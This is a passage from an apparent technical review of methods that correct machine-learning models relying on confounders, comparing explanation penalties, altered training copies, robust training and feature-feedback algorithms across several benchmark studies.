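Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising *λ*₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are of similar size at the start of training. In their tests, accuracy on unconfounded data was also highest at this setting, and a tenfold error in *λ*₁ made little difference. When the penalty was far larger than the cross-entropy, the network did no better than guessing.

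The right penalty strength depends on the method. The next table shows the strengths Friedrich and colleagues used on Decoy MNIST and on a version with pictures of clothing, and the training times on Decoy MNIST.

| Term added to the loss | Strength, digits | Strength, clothing | Training time, digits (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96 |
| Input gradients | 10 | 100 | 492 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 291 |
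| Influence functions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,009 |
| CDEP | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 451 |
| HINT (simpler version) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 286 |

For HINT, the best penalty strength differed by a factor of 10,000 between two datasets with the same confounder. Friedrich and colleagues chose the strengths by accuracy on test pictures without a usable decoy, and they acknowledge that real projects may have no such pictures. Some runs collapsed into random guessing, which the researchers prevented by capping the penalty.

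An input-gradient penalty makes training more demanding mainly because the penalty already contains a derivative, and gradient descent has to differentiate it again to find how each weight affects it. Rieger and colleagues point out that this more than doubles the memory needed. Because of this, they had to use small batches and could not search widely for good settings when training a large network on skin-lesion photographs. The gradient penalty then lowered the network's score for ranking malignant lesions above benign ones from 0.87 to 0.75, on test pictures without the coloured patches that served as the confounder. CDEP raised the score to 0.89, but removing the pictures with patches from the training data gave 0.88.

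CDEP avoids the second derivative, and Rieger and colleagues describe it as often far faster than gradient methods. But in their measurements on Decoy MNIST, it took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty, and used more memory. Its advantage appears when developers freeze a network's early layers and retrain only the last ones, because CDEP then needs no gradients for the frozen part. Shao and colleagues report that influence functions took only slightly longer, 9 minutes compared with 7, but in Friedrich and colleagues' larger network, the influence penalty took twice as long as the gradient penalty.

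Input gradients also describe only the effect of small changes. A network can have a gradient of zero at one shade of grey and still make a different prediction at another shade, unless it is smooth in between.

### Penalties for transformers and vision-language models

Researchers still use the same general method, now on newer networks than those they developed it for. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) writes the loss as a prediction term plus a weighted explanation term, and notes that systems combining images and language commonly use boxes or masks as the target. The target can also come from physics, as in one project the paper cites, where researchers train a model to match the stress field around the tip of a crack.

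Many current image models are transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) argues that plain input gradients are less stable for these models.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a relevance map, computed by passing the network's output score backwards through the layers and dividing it among the patches. If *Φ*ⱼ is the relevance of patch *j*, between 0 and 1, each patch inside the mask adds −log *Φ*ⱼ to the loss, and each patch outside adds −log(1 − *Φ*ⱼ). The loss averages these terms separately for the two areas, rewarding relevance inside the mask and penalising it outside. Another term raises the probability of the class that the network already predicts, which keeps accuracy from collapsing.

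Two models make the masks automatically. A language model lists features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a segmentation model finds them in the pictures. The researchers adjusted trained networks with 1,500 pictures, three for each of 500 classes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard models tend to misclassify, average accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points for those classes and 8 for classes not shown in the 1,500 pictures.

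Elisha and colleagues also removed each part of the loss in turn, which gives a direct comparison of reward and penalty:

| Version of the loss | Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | Art, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 16.1% | 33.8% |
| Full loss | 24.1% | 36.3% |
| Without the penalty outside the mask | 19.1% | 35.1% |
| Without the reward inside the mask | 24.1% | 34.4% |

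The penalty accounts for most of the gain on the difficult photographs, where the reward adds nothing measurable. The reward matters more on the artworks, which often lack complex backgrounds. The penalty also had more than twice the reward's weight in the loss. The paper's tables give 24%, 26% and 28% for the full method on the same network and difficult photographs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

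Automatic masks save people from making masks by hand, but a program then decides what counts as a valid reason. Elisha and colleagues say that water can legitimately help a model recognise a duck, but in the landbird and waterbird pictures, water is the confounder.

Other recent work guides attention directly. *Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses automatic masks to direct the layers that connect words to image regions. In the last stage of training, the masks depend on the question, so the relevant region can differ between questions about the same picture. *FVG-PT* (2026) uses masks of the main object to steer the attention of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It reports that attention tends to drift away from the main object in pictures that CLIP misclassifies. HINT's failed test of attention is a reason for caution about both methods,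 because a model can attend to the right region and still not base its answer on it.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) adapts the penalty to language models. A language model converts each token, a word or part of one, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of misleading tokens. One version also replaces these tokens, one after another, with whichever alternative produces the largest gradient, and applies the penalty to the altered text. This tests the model on other words as well as on tiny changes to the original ones. But the replacements come from a fixed list of misleading words that someone has to supply before training.

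## What else can a learner do with a correction?

The explanation penalty only works for models with gradients, which rules out decision trees, for example. It also requires a developer to rewrite the training loss. The developer can avoid both problems by turning the correction into extra training examples, which any model that learns from examples can use.

### Altered copies

CAIPI, the method Teso and Kersting built to try out XIL, works this way. It explains its predictions with LIME. For each part of an explanation that a person strikes out, it adds several counterexamples (altered copies of the example with the same label) to the training data. It replaces the struck-out part with a random value, a chosen alternative, or the corresponding part of another training example from the same class. The last option does little when most of the class shares the confounder, because the replacement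 then looks like the original.

With three copies per part, striking out two words in a newsgroup post adds six posts.

A small example shows how the copies change a linear classifier. Let the score be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the relevant feature and *x*₂ is the confounder. The training set has one positive example at (1, 1) and one negative example at (−1, −1). A support vector machine chooses the smallest weights that give every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1. Examples that score exactly 1 or −1 are said to lie on the margin. If "smallest" means the smallest sum of squared weights, then *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5, so the classifier relies on both features equally.

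Now the person strikes out *x*₂, and the program adds a positive copy at (1, −1) and a negative copy at (−1, 1). The original positive example requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 1, and its copy requires *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0.

Teso and Kersting give the general argument. Any two copies of an example that lie on the margin have the same score, so the dot product of the weights and the difference between the copies is zero. Since the copies differ only in the irrelevant feature, that feature's weight must be zero.

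This argument needs two examples on the margin that differ in the confounder, and copies that change the confounder only modestly may not provide them. Suppose the program moves *x*₂ only halfway to zero, so the copies are at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The smallest weights are then 0.8 and 0.4. The copies lie on the margin, the originals lie beyond it, and the classifier still uses the confounder.

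### How well the copies work

Teso and Kersting tested the method on a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. As in Decoy MNIST, a corner patch revealed the class in the training pictures only. In the copies, the patch had a random shade. Schramowski and colleagues later published the training accuracies as well.

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
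|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| One copy per picture | 93% | 82% |
| Three copies per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Five copies per picture | 92% | 85% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89% | 85% |

A single copy gave most of the gain, and three copies worked as well as the gradient penalty. But a simulated user corrected every training picture without error, and the copies made the training set two to six times as large.

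The copies also need a suitable model. Teso and Kersting reused Ross and colleagues' images of coloured pixels, in which a rule about the corners and a rule about the top row both fit every image. They trained support vector machines on features that record whether two pixels have the same colour. A simulated user marked pixels as irrelevant if they were not part of the rule the researchers had chosen.

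These corrections had little effect on a standard machine, whose L2 penalty keeps the sum of squared weights small. It continued to use both rules. The corrections had a clear effect on a version whose L1 penalty keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values small. That version at first relied mainly on the top-row rule, which needs fewer features, but the corrections moved it towards the corner rule.

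Teso and Kersting attribute the difference to sparsity. An L1 penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, which suits a rule that depends on a few features. An L2 penalty tends to spread weight across many features, so keeping both rules adds little to the penalty. Likewise, in the two-feature example with the cautious copies, an L2 machine leaves a weight of 0.4 on the confounder, while an L1 machine ends with weights of 1 and 0.

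### When altered copies do harm

A randomly shaded patch looks natural when the test pictures have such patches too, but other alterations can produce examples that would never occur in practice. *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations*, by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), examines this problem for graphs, which are points joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The explanation of a graph's label is the part of the graph that determines the label, and a program can make altered copies by changing only the edges outside that part.

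Explanations can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. In one example, every graph consists of two separate loops. One loop can have any length above five, and the other has three points in the first class and four in the second. If a learner can represent any rule and sees only labels, no fixed number of examples is sure to be enough, because new lengths keep appearing. A learner that also receives the explanations has only two cases to learn.

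Their second example shows how copies can mislead the learner. Graphs in the first class contain a loop and have *n* edges, while graphs in the second contain a star and have *n* + 1 edges. The learner can only count edges. From labels alone, it needs one graph of each class to classify everything correctly. If a program adds an edge to a copy of a graph from the first class, the copy has the edge count of the second class but the label of the first, so the learner's data become contradictory.

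The edge count is a shortcut, and a correction is supposed to contradict it. The copies do harm because the learner cannot represent the better rule and because real graphs with loops never have *n* + 1 edges.

Zheng and colleagues found both effects in experiments. On a synthetic dataset, one network trained on four graphs reached more than 90% accuracy with realistic copies and about 75% without copies. On a dataset of molecules, removing 30% of the edges outside the explanation produced unrealistic copies, and one of two networks was less accurate when trained with them than without them. Their method removes only a few edges and gives the copies a small weight in the loss.

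### Turning advice into new examples

When a prediction is wrong, the person using CAIPI gives only the correct label. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that also uses the explanation in such cases. The person marks a feature as evidence for or against a class. The program then collects unlabelled examples that contain the feature, labels them as the advice implies, and retrains the model. It can give more weight to examples similar to the one the person saw, since the advice may not apply to others. For example, a computer scientist who wants more papers about "BERT" means a language model, but in biology the word can refer to a gene.

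Suppose a classifier mistakes a picture of skiing for skateboarding because of the helmet. The user marks the skis as evidence against skateboarding. The program then finds the 50 image regions most similar to the skis and adds the pictures that contain them as negative examples of skateboarding. In CAIPI, the user would instead mark the helmet as irrelevant. The negative labels are guesses, and would be wrong for a picture that contained both skis and a skateboard.

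Lee and colleagues tested the method on 20 image classifiers that each started with two labelled pictures. Their average accuracy was 66.8%. Two more labelled pictures raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, and advice about two pictures raised it by 9.3. A program derived the advice partly from existing outlines of the objects. When the classifiers started with ten labelled pictures, advice no longer helped more than labels, raising accuracy by 0.6 points compared with 0.9. Word corrections in EluciDebug were also most useful when labels were scarce.

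The researchers also added the method to a website that recommends computer science papers. In a study, all 21 participants felt more in control when they could vote on topics as well as papers. But when they rated the quality of the recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, the ratings did not differ significantly.

Any loop that collects corrections through explanations can run short of new things to correct, as the website showed. If a user votes for "fairness", papers about fairness rise in the list and their explanations mention "fairness" again, so the user soon has few new terms to vote on. Lee and colleagues responded by choosing the displayed terms partly at random, so that less important ones also appeared. This gave users more to correct, but the explanations no longer listed the terms that mattered most.

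### Training against the worst change

CAIPI alters the confounder at random. A program could instead search for the alteration that hurts the model most, which Teso and Kersting mention as future work. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues developed this idea into an alternative to the gradient penalty, which they argue has a basic weakness.

The gradient penalty is limited because input gradients only describe the effect of small changes around each training example. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, which a network should classify by horizontal position while ignoring vertical position, so the ideal boundary between the classes is a vertical line. With the gradient penalty, the network's boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved overall. It became straight only when they also added a strong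 penalty on large weights, which makes the whole function smoother.

They prove a related result for Gaussian processes, statistical models with an explicit setting for how quickly the fitted function can vary. Even if the function's slope along the irrelevant feature is zero at every training example, changing that feature can still change the prediction, by at least an amount that grows with the size of the change and with how quickly the function varies. Making the function very smooth reduces this effect. In a neural network, however, developers usually cannot smooth the function along one input without smoothing it along the others, so the network also responds less to the relevant features.

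Heo and colleagues instead add a second prediction loss:

*ℓ*(*x*) + *λ* max *ℓ*(*x* + *A* · *ε*)

Here *ℓ* is the cross-entropy, and *A* and *λ* are again the annotation mask and the strength of the added term. The maximum is over all changes *ε* that move no value by more than a chosen limit. Multiplying by the mask confines the changes to the irrelevant features. The network therefore has to give the right answer even for the most damaging change to those features.

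If the decoy in the logistic model with a true feature and a decoy can move by up to 2, it can fall from 1 to −1. The cross-entropy then rises from 0.018 to 0.69 for the model with weights (2, 2), but stays at 0.018 for the model with weights (4, 0). A model can avoid the gradient penalty by being undecided, but it can't avoid this term that way, because an undecided prediction also has a cross-entropy of 0.69.

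A second theorem gives an upper limit on how much the prediction can change. The limit is proportional to coverage multiplied by how quickly the function varies. Coverage measures how well training has dealt with different values of the irrelevant feature. It is the largest distance along that feature from any possible input to the nearest input on which the model has a low loss, so smaller is better. Better training can therefore reduce the limit without extra smoothing, and if the loss is low everywhere, the limit is zero. Both theorems concern Gaussian processes with two features, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

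Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a neural network. Heo and colleagues compare three approximations:

- Random changes: the program averages the loss over several noisy versions of the masked region, much as CAIPI does with its copies.
- Gradient search: the program repeatedly adjusts the masked region in the direction that increases the loss. It may miss the worst change.
- Interval bounds: the program gives each masked value a range and calculates the range of scores that could result. It then trains on the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. This covers every allowed change, but works poorly for large networks.

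Robust training becomes harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. Heo and colleagues show this for random changes, using a linear model with one noisy relevant feature and *D* irrelevant features, each of which equals the answer in the training data. The relevant feature gets a weight of *K*/(*K* + *D*), where *K* is larger when that feature is less noisy. If *K* is 10, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 with 90. This happens because independent noise on many features largely cancels out, so their average remains a reliable shortcut.

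The researchers therefore also combined robust training with the gradient penalty. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of test pictures, because an average can hide a shortcut that lowers accuracy on only some of them.

| Training method | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
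| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Gradient search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Gradient search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The decoy in the digit task fills half the picture and can appear on either side of the digit, so it is harder to ignore than the small square in Ross and colleagues' version. Neither the gradient penalty nor interval bounds solved this task alone. The gradient penalty reduced the decoy's gradients almost to zero, but it also reduced the digit's, and the decoy's were still about a quarter as large. With interval bounds, the decoy's gradients were larger than with the penalty but only a twentieth as large as the digit's. Combining the two methods kept the decoy's gradients small both in absolute terms and relative to the digit's.

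The digit results also depended on favourable conditions, because Heo and colleagues, like Friedrich and colleagues, chose their settings using pictures in which the decoy no longer matched the digit.

In the skin lesion data, the confounder was a coloured patch that appeared only in pictures of harmless lesions. Combining gradient search with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 56% to 70%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 80% to 70%. The gradient penalty alone lowered accuracy on cancers to 63%. A hospital might not accept a correction that leads to more missed cancers, even if the model's reasons are better.

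On a six-class set of ordinary photographs, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96% to 88%, while gradient search lowered it only to 94% and the combined method to 95%. These last two methods also made the network depend less on irrelevant regions than the gradient penalty did. However, searching for damaging changes requires extra computation, and Heo and colleagues did not test incomplete masks.

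### Rules with guarantees

Unlike the methods so far, the one in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, by Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), guarantees a limit on how many corrections a person will have to make. It applies to a program that learns logical rules and explains a prediction by naming an earlier example with the same label. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label and a feature that separates the two examples.

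For instance, the program might classify a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and that it lives in water. This feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It does not separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too.

The program keeps a list of rules, each with a label, a representative example and one or more conditions. If a new animal meets the conditions of a rule, the program predicts that rule's label. If the prediction is wrong, the program adds a condition to the rule so that it no longer covers the new animal. If no rule applies, the program predicts the label of the first animal it saw. If that prediction is wrong, the program creates a new rule from the teacher's feature.

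Dasgupta and colleagues ran the program on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features, starting with a frog. These four mistakes from that run show how the rules develop:

| Animal | Prediction and explanation | Correction | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herring | Amphibian, like the frog | Fish, because it has no legs | No legs: fish |
| Sea snake | Fish, like the herring | Reptile, because it has no fins | No legs and has fins: fish |
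| Sea snake, later | Amphibian, like the frog | Reptile, because it has a tail | Has a tail: reptile |
| Newt | Reptile, like the sea snake | Amphibian, because it has legs | Has a tail and no legs: reptile |

The program got the sea snake wrong twice because the first correction only narrowed the rule for fish. No rule covered the sea snake until the second correction created one. After 14 mistakes, the program had eight rules and a default label, and it made no more mistakes.

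The guarantee requires that the examples fall into *m* groups, which are unknown to the program. All members of a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every member of one and false of every member of the other. The teacher must name such a feature in each correction. Such groups exist whenever a decision tree with *m* leaves can express the right classification. Each leaf is a group, and the paths to any two leaves split at a question that gives the separating feature.

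Under these assumptions, the program makes at most *m*² mistakes, because each mistake adds exactly one condition to the list and the list can hold at most *m*² conditions. The new condition goes either in a new rule or in an existing one. Each of the *m* groups has at most one rule, because a group's rule always covers all of its members, so they never trigger a second one. A rule starts with one condition and gains at most one more for each of the other *m* − 1 groups, so it has at most *m* conditions.

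The limit does not depend on how many features exist, even if there are infinitely many. This is a large advantage over learning from labels alone, which is computationally intractable for closely related kinds of logical formula. If the teacher uses only *k* different features, the limit falls to *km*.

But the guarantee only concerns wrong predictions. The teacher gives no feedback when a prediction is correct, so the learner can remain right for the wrong reasons. One of the final rules in the animal test classified any animal as an insect if it did not live in water and no earlier rule applied. This worked for the 101 animals, but living out of water isn't a sensible reason to call an animal an insect. The teacher in that test was a program that picked at random any feature separating the two animals, and Dasgupta and colleagues expect a person to choose better.

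### What happens when the teacher is wrong

Real teachers make mistakes, and some animals, such as the platypus, do not fit simple rules. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) calls both cases exceptions. The original program could treat an exception as correct and create more groups to fit it, but Dasgupta and Sabato prove that a single group with one exception can require more groups than there are features, so the guarantee becomes meaningless when the number of features is unlimited.

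Their program protects its rules by adding a condition only after the teacher has given the same feature more often than exceptions could account for. It also deletes a rule when the teacher has given too many different features for it. This works, but the delay in adding conditions leads to many more mistakes.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a simpler solution. The program adds each condition immediately, as in the original version, but starts new rules with no conditions and deletes any rule that reaches *m* conditions. A rule unaffected by exceptions never needs more than *m* − 1 conditions, so the program only deletes rules that an exception has created or altered. With at most *k* exceptions, it makes no more than *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk* mistakes.

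For ten groups and five exceptions, this limit is 140, compared with 915 for Dasgupta and Sabato's program if all five exceptions could involve the same feature. Each exception can still cause up to *m* further mistakes. Sabato shows that this number can fall to about six on average if every group has its own label, because the program can then identify which rule needs repair. Nobody knows whether the same is possible when groups share labels.

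*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, by Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), removes the assumption about groups. A teacher can now combine any labelling rule with any rule for choosing which feature to name for each pair of examples. The program knows a set of possible teachers that includes the real one. For any such set, Bar Oz and colleagues define a dimension, *d*, which equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a program without random choices can guarantee.

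One example shows how much a single correction can help. Each input is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and the label is the value at one fixed position, which the program does not know. With labels alone, an opponent who chooses the inputs can force a mistake in every round, because infinitely many positions always remain possible. With feature feedback, the program predicts 0 and cites the all-zeros sequence as its explanation. When it first makes a mistake, the teacher names the position that separates the input from the all-zeros sequence, and the program makes no more errors, so the dimension is 1.

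This power means that a wrong correction can cause many mistakes. If the teacher departs from their rules in at most *k* rounds, a program can limit its mistakes to (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* by starting again whenever it has made more than *d* mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some sets of teachers no program can do much better. In their construction, a program can work out the labelling rule from *d* features given for the same earlier example, but learns nothing about the rule from fewer. If that example had the wrong label, the features are useless, but the program cannot discover this until it has made *d* mistakes. One departure can therefore add about *d* further mistakes. When a program learns from labels alone and many of them are wrong, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run.

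The theorems require a lot of a teacher. In the version with groups, a person has to name a feature that holds for one whole group and for no member of another, without having seen the groups. Someone comparing a sea snake with a herring could easily choose a feature that separates only those two animals, which would count as an exception. Dasgupta and Sabato also require the teacher to give the same feature whenever the same two groups come up. In the general version, the program has to know in advance how every possible teacher would respond to every pair of examples. The guarantees allow for errors, but their practical value depends on how large *k* is, which only experiments with people can show.

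## Do corrections remove shortcuts that are already known?

The designers of most correction methods tested them with their own networks and settings. Friedrich and colleagues ran six methods under the same conditions: the input-gradient, Grad-CAM and influence-function penalties, CDEP, the simpler version of HINT, and counterexamples. A simulated user corrected every training picture with a perfect mask of the confounder or, for HINT, of the relevant object.

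Two of the three datasets, Decoy MNIST and its clothing version, Decoy Fashion-MNIST, had grey corner squares planted as confounders. The third, ISIC19, contains about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions and has a natural confounder, the coloured patches beside some of the harmless lesions. The researchers left pictures with patches out of the main test set so that relying on the patches could not improve a network's score there.

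| Correction | Digits with decoys | Clothing with decoys | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| None, and no squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

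On the digits, every method brought test accuracy close to that of a network trained without decoys. On the clothing pictures, the input-gradient penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy, the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP recovered about two thirds of it, and HINT recovered none. On the skin lesions, no method raised accuracy, and the influence-function penalty lowered it by eight points.

### The wrong-reason score

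Accuracy reveals a shortcut only if the test pictures lack it. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the confounder each network's explanation still highlighted. To compute this wrong-reason score, they set negative values in the saliency map to zero, scaled the rest to between 0 and 1, and counted a pixel as highlighted if its value exceeded a threshold, which could be the average over all the test maps. The score is the percentage of the confounder's pixels that are highlighted. For example, if 4 of the 16 pixels in a decoy square are highlighted, the score is 25%.

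The next table gives the scores on the digits with decoys, according to three kinds of explanation.

| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 39% | 60% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0% | 13% | 32% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 12% | 2% | 33% |
| Influence-function penalty | 2% | 15% | 38% |
| CDEP | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| HINT | 12% | 47% | 54% |
| Counterexamples | 7% | 15% | 37% |

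A penalty lowers the score most on the explanation used in training, since training minimises that score directly. The input-gradient penalty reduced the score to zero when input gradients supplied the explanation, but LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. A developer who checks a corrected model with the explainer used to correct it will therefore get too favourable a result. However, both of these penalties also lowered the scores on explanations that they had not trained on.

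The explanations sometimes contradicted each other or the accuracy. HINT raised accuracy on the digits by almost 18 points, but Grad-CAM highlighted more of the square than before. In the paper's example of an uncorrected digit network, accuracy showed that the network relied on the squares, but the Grad-CAM map did not highlight the square at all, so a person looking at the map would have found nothing to correct.

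### Incomplete and meaningless masks

People will not supply a perfect mask for every picture, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with worse ones. An incomplete mask covered half of the correct region. An arbitrary mask covered a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, which contained neither a decoy nor anything relevant. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected network.

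| Correction | Digits: arbitrary | Digits: half | Digits: correct | Clothing: arbitrary | Clothing: half | Clothing: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
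| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

On the digits, CDEP gained 17.8 points from arbitrary masks, almost as much as from correct ones. Arbitrary masks contain no useful information, so most of the gain from correct masks cannot come from what the user marked. The penalty may constrain the network in some general way that happens to weaken the shortcut. Empty masks brought only 3.5 points, which is within the variation between runs, so the effect seems to need a marked region, even if it is the wrong one.

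A rise in accuracy after a correction therefore does not prove that the model used the correction. Researchers also have to show that a meaningless correction does not produce the same rise, and few studies include that control.

With the influence-function penalty, by contrast, arbitrary masks lowered accuracy by 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing. Results varied widely between runs, and the researchers presume that training collapsed and left the model guessing. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) argues from experiments and learning theory that poor masks generally lower accuracy, but the comparison of six methods suggests that the size of the drop depends heavily on the method.

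Incomplete masks worked nearly as well as correct ones for the input-gradient penalty on the digits. Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete masks this way in general, which is too generous to some of the other methods. With incomplete masks, the Grad-CAM penalty lost about half of its gain on the digits, and counterexamples lost most of theirs on both datasets because the altered copies still contained half of the square. On the clothing, HINT gained nothing from correct masks, yet masks of half the garment raised its accuracy by 21 points. The researchers attribute the failure with correct masks to the weakness of rewarding right reasons, but rewarding the right region can evidently work on these pictures, so the failure may have more to do with the settings.

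Friedrich and colleagues also varied the number and timing of the corrections. The input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the decoys, while counterexamples needed considerably more. To test timing, they trained networks for 50 passes through the data before switching the corrections on. This is closer to practice, where people usually discover a shortcut in a finished model. Four of the methods recovered, although accuracy under the input-gradient penalty first dropped sharply. CDEP and the influence-function penalty did not recover.

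### Marking what is wrong or what is right

HINT and the penalties differ in their formulas as well as in what the user marks, so comparing them does not show which kind of mark is more useful. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee compared the two kinds of mark using Grad-CAM for both in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2022). They trained networks on two sets of clothing pictures with bright corner squares. The choice of corner was random in one set and depended on the class in the other. The masks, again perfect and supplied without users, marked either the square as spurious or the garment as valid.

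The researchers measured overlap with the Dice score, which is 0 when the explanation and a region do not overlap and 1 when they coincide.

| Marked region | Overlap with garment, random corner | Overlap with garment, corner by class | Accuracy, random corner | Accuracy, corner by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.21 | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Garment | 0.44 | 0.44 | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| Square | 0.65 | 0.70 | 85.5% | 86.2% |

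Marking the square moved the explanation onto the garment more effectively than marking the garment. Hagos and colleagues conclude that developers should collect marks of spurious regions, and they consider the better explanations worth the small loss of accuracy.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether corrections remove shortcuts, because the uncorrected networks were the most accurate on both datasets. Their accuracy of about 88% is close to the 89% that Friedrich and colleagues' network reached on clothing without any squares, so the squares had apparently done little harm. The explanations' overlap with the square is also inconclusive. It was at most 0.05 in every version, but the square has only 16 pixels, which keeps the Dice score low whatever the network does. An explanation that covered half the picture, including the entire square, would score only 0.08.

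### When clean pictures are scarce

Researchers who plant a confounder can also make as many clean pictures as they like and use them to choose the strength of a penalty. Delzer and Bender (2026) made the test harder in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used small training sets in which the confounder almost always accompanied the label, and kept the same imbalance in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings.

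One study compared three methods based on explanations with two that use none. One of those two trains the model to improve on the group of pictures where it does worst, and the other retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. The methods based on explanations generally did better, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It uses an explainer to change pictures just enough to reverse the model's decision, then adds the changed pictures to the training data.

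All the other methods required labels showing which pictures contained the confounder. Labelling pictures by hand is often impractical, and an automatic tool that groups similar saliency maps worked poorly when the exceptions were rare or the features complex. Delzer and Bender also found that the validation data contained too few exceptions to choose settings reliably. A developer who knows that a shortcut exists therefore still needs examples without it to tell whether the correction has worked.

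### Coloured patches and dark corners

On the skin-lesion data, where the confounder occurs naturally, no method raised accuracy, but some greatly changed the explanations. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the wrong-reason score for the coloured patches fell from 35% to 1% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 64% to 35% when measured with LIME. Counterexamples hardly changed any of the scores.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested the networks on a second set, in which the cancers were the same but the harmless lesions had patches. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on this set and 88.4% on the set without patches. The researchers took such a gap as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent. The Grad-CAM penalty narrowed the gap only from 4.6 points to 3.9, and the input-gradient penalty widened it to 6.1. However, the two sets use different images of harmless lesions, so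 part of the gap may be unrelated to the patches.

Overall accuracy can also hide opposite changes on harmless lesions and cancers, such as those Heo and colleagues found when they reported results for each separately.

Accuracy may also have stayed the same because the patches were not the only confounder. After the input-gradient penalty had discouraged the use of patches, Grad-CAM maps highlighted the dark corners that some of the photographs have. The network had not been told to ignore these corners because nobody had thought of them. Friedrich and colleagues see this as a strength of the loop, since correcting one confounder helped them discover another. It also shows that marking only known confounders is of limited use, because the network can switch to another one. HINT's maps pointed to the lesion more reliably, and the researchers suggest combining both kinds of feedback.

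### Sugar beet leaves on agar

A mask that marks everything outside the relevant object would also cover confounders that nobody has noticed. Schramowski and colleagues used such masks in a study of plant disease. Biologists infected sugar beet plants with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*, which causes leaf spot, and punched discs out of the leaves. They laid the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed each one on up to five consecutive days, along with discs from untreated plants. Only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

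The camera was hyperspectral, meaning it recorded many narrow bands of light, including some beyond the visible range. The researchers trained one network on these images and another on colour images made from three of the bands. The hyperspectral network distinguished infected from healthy discs with a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of its accuracies on the two classes), which seemed too high for such a hard task.

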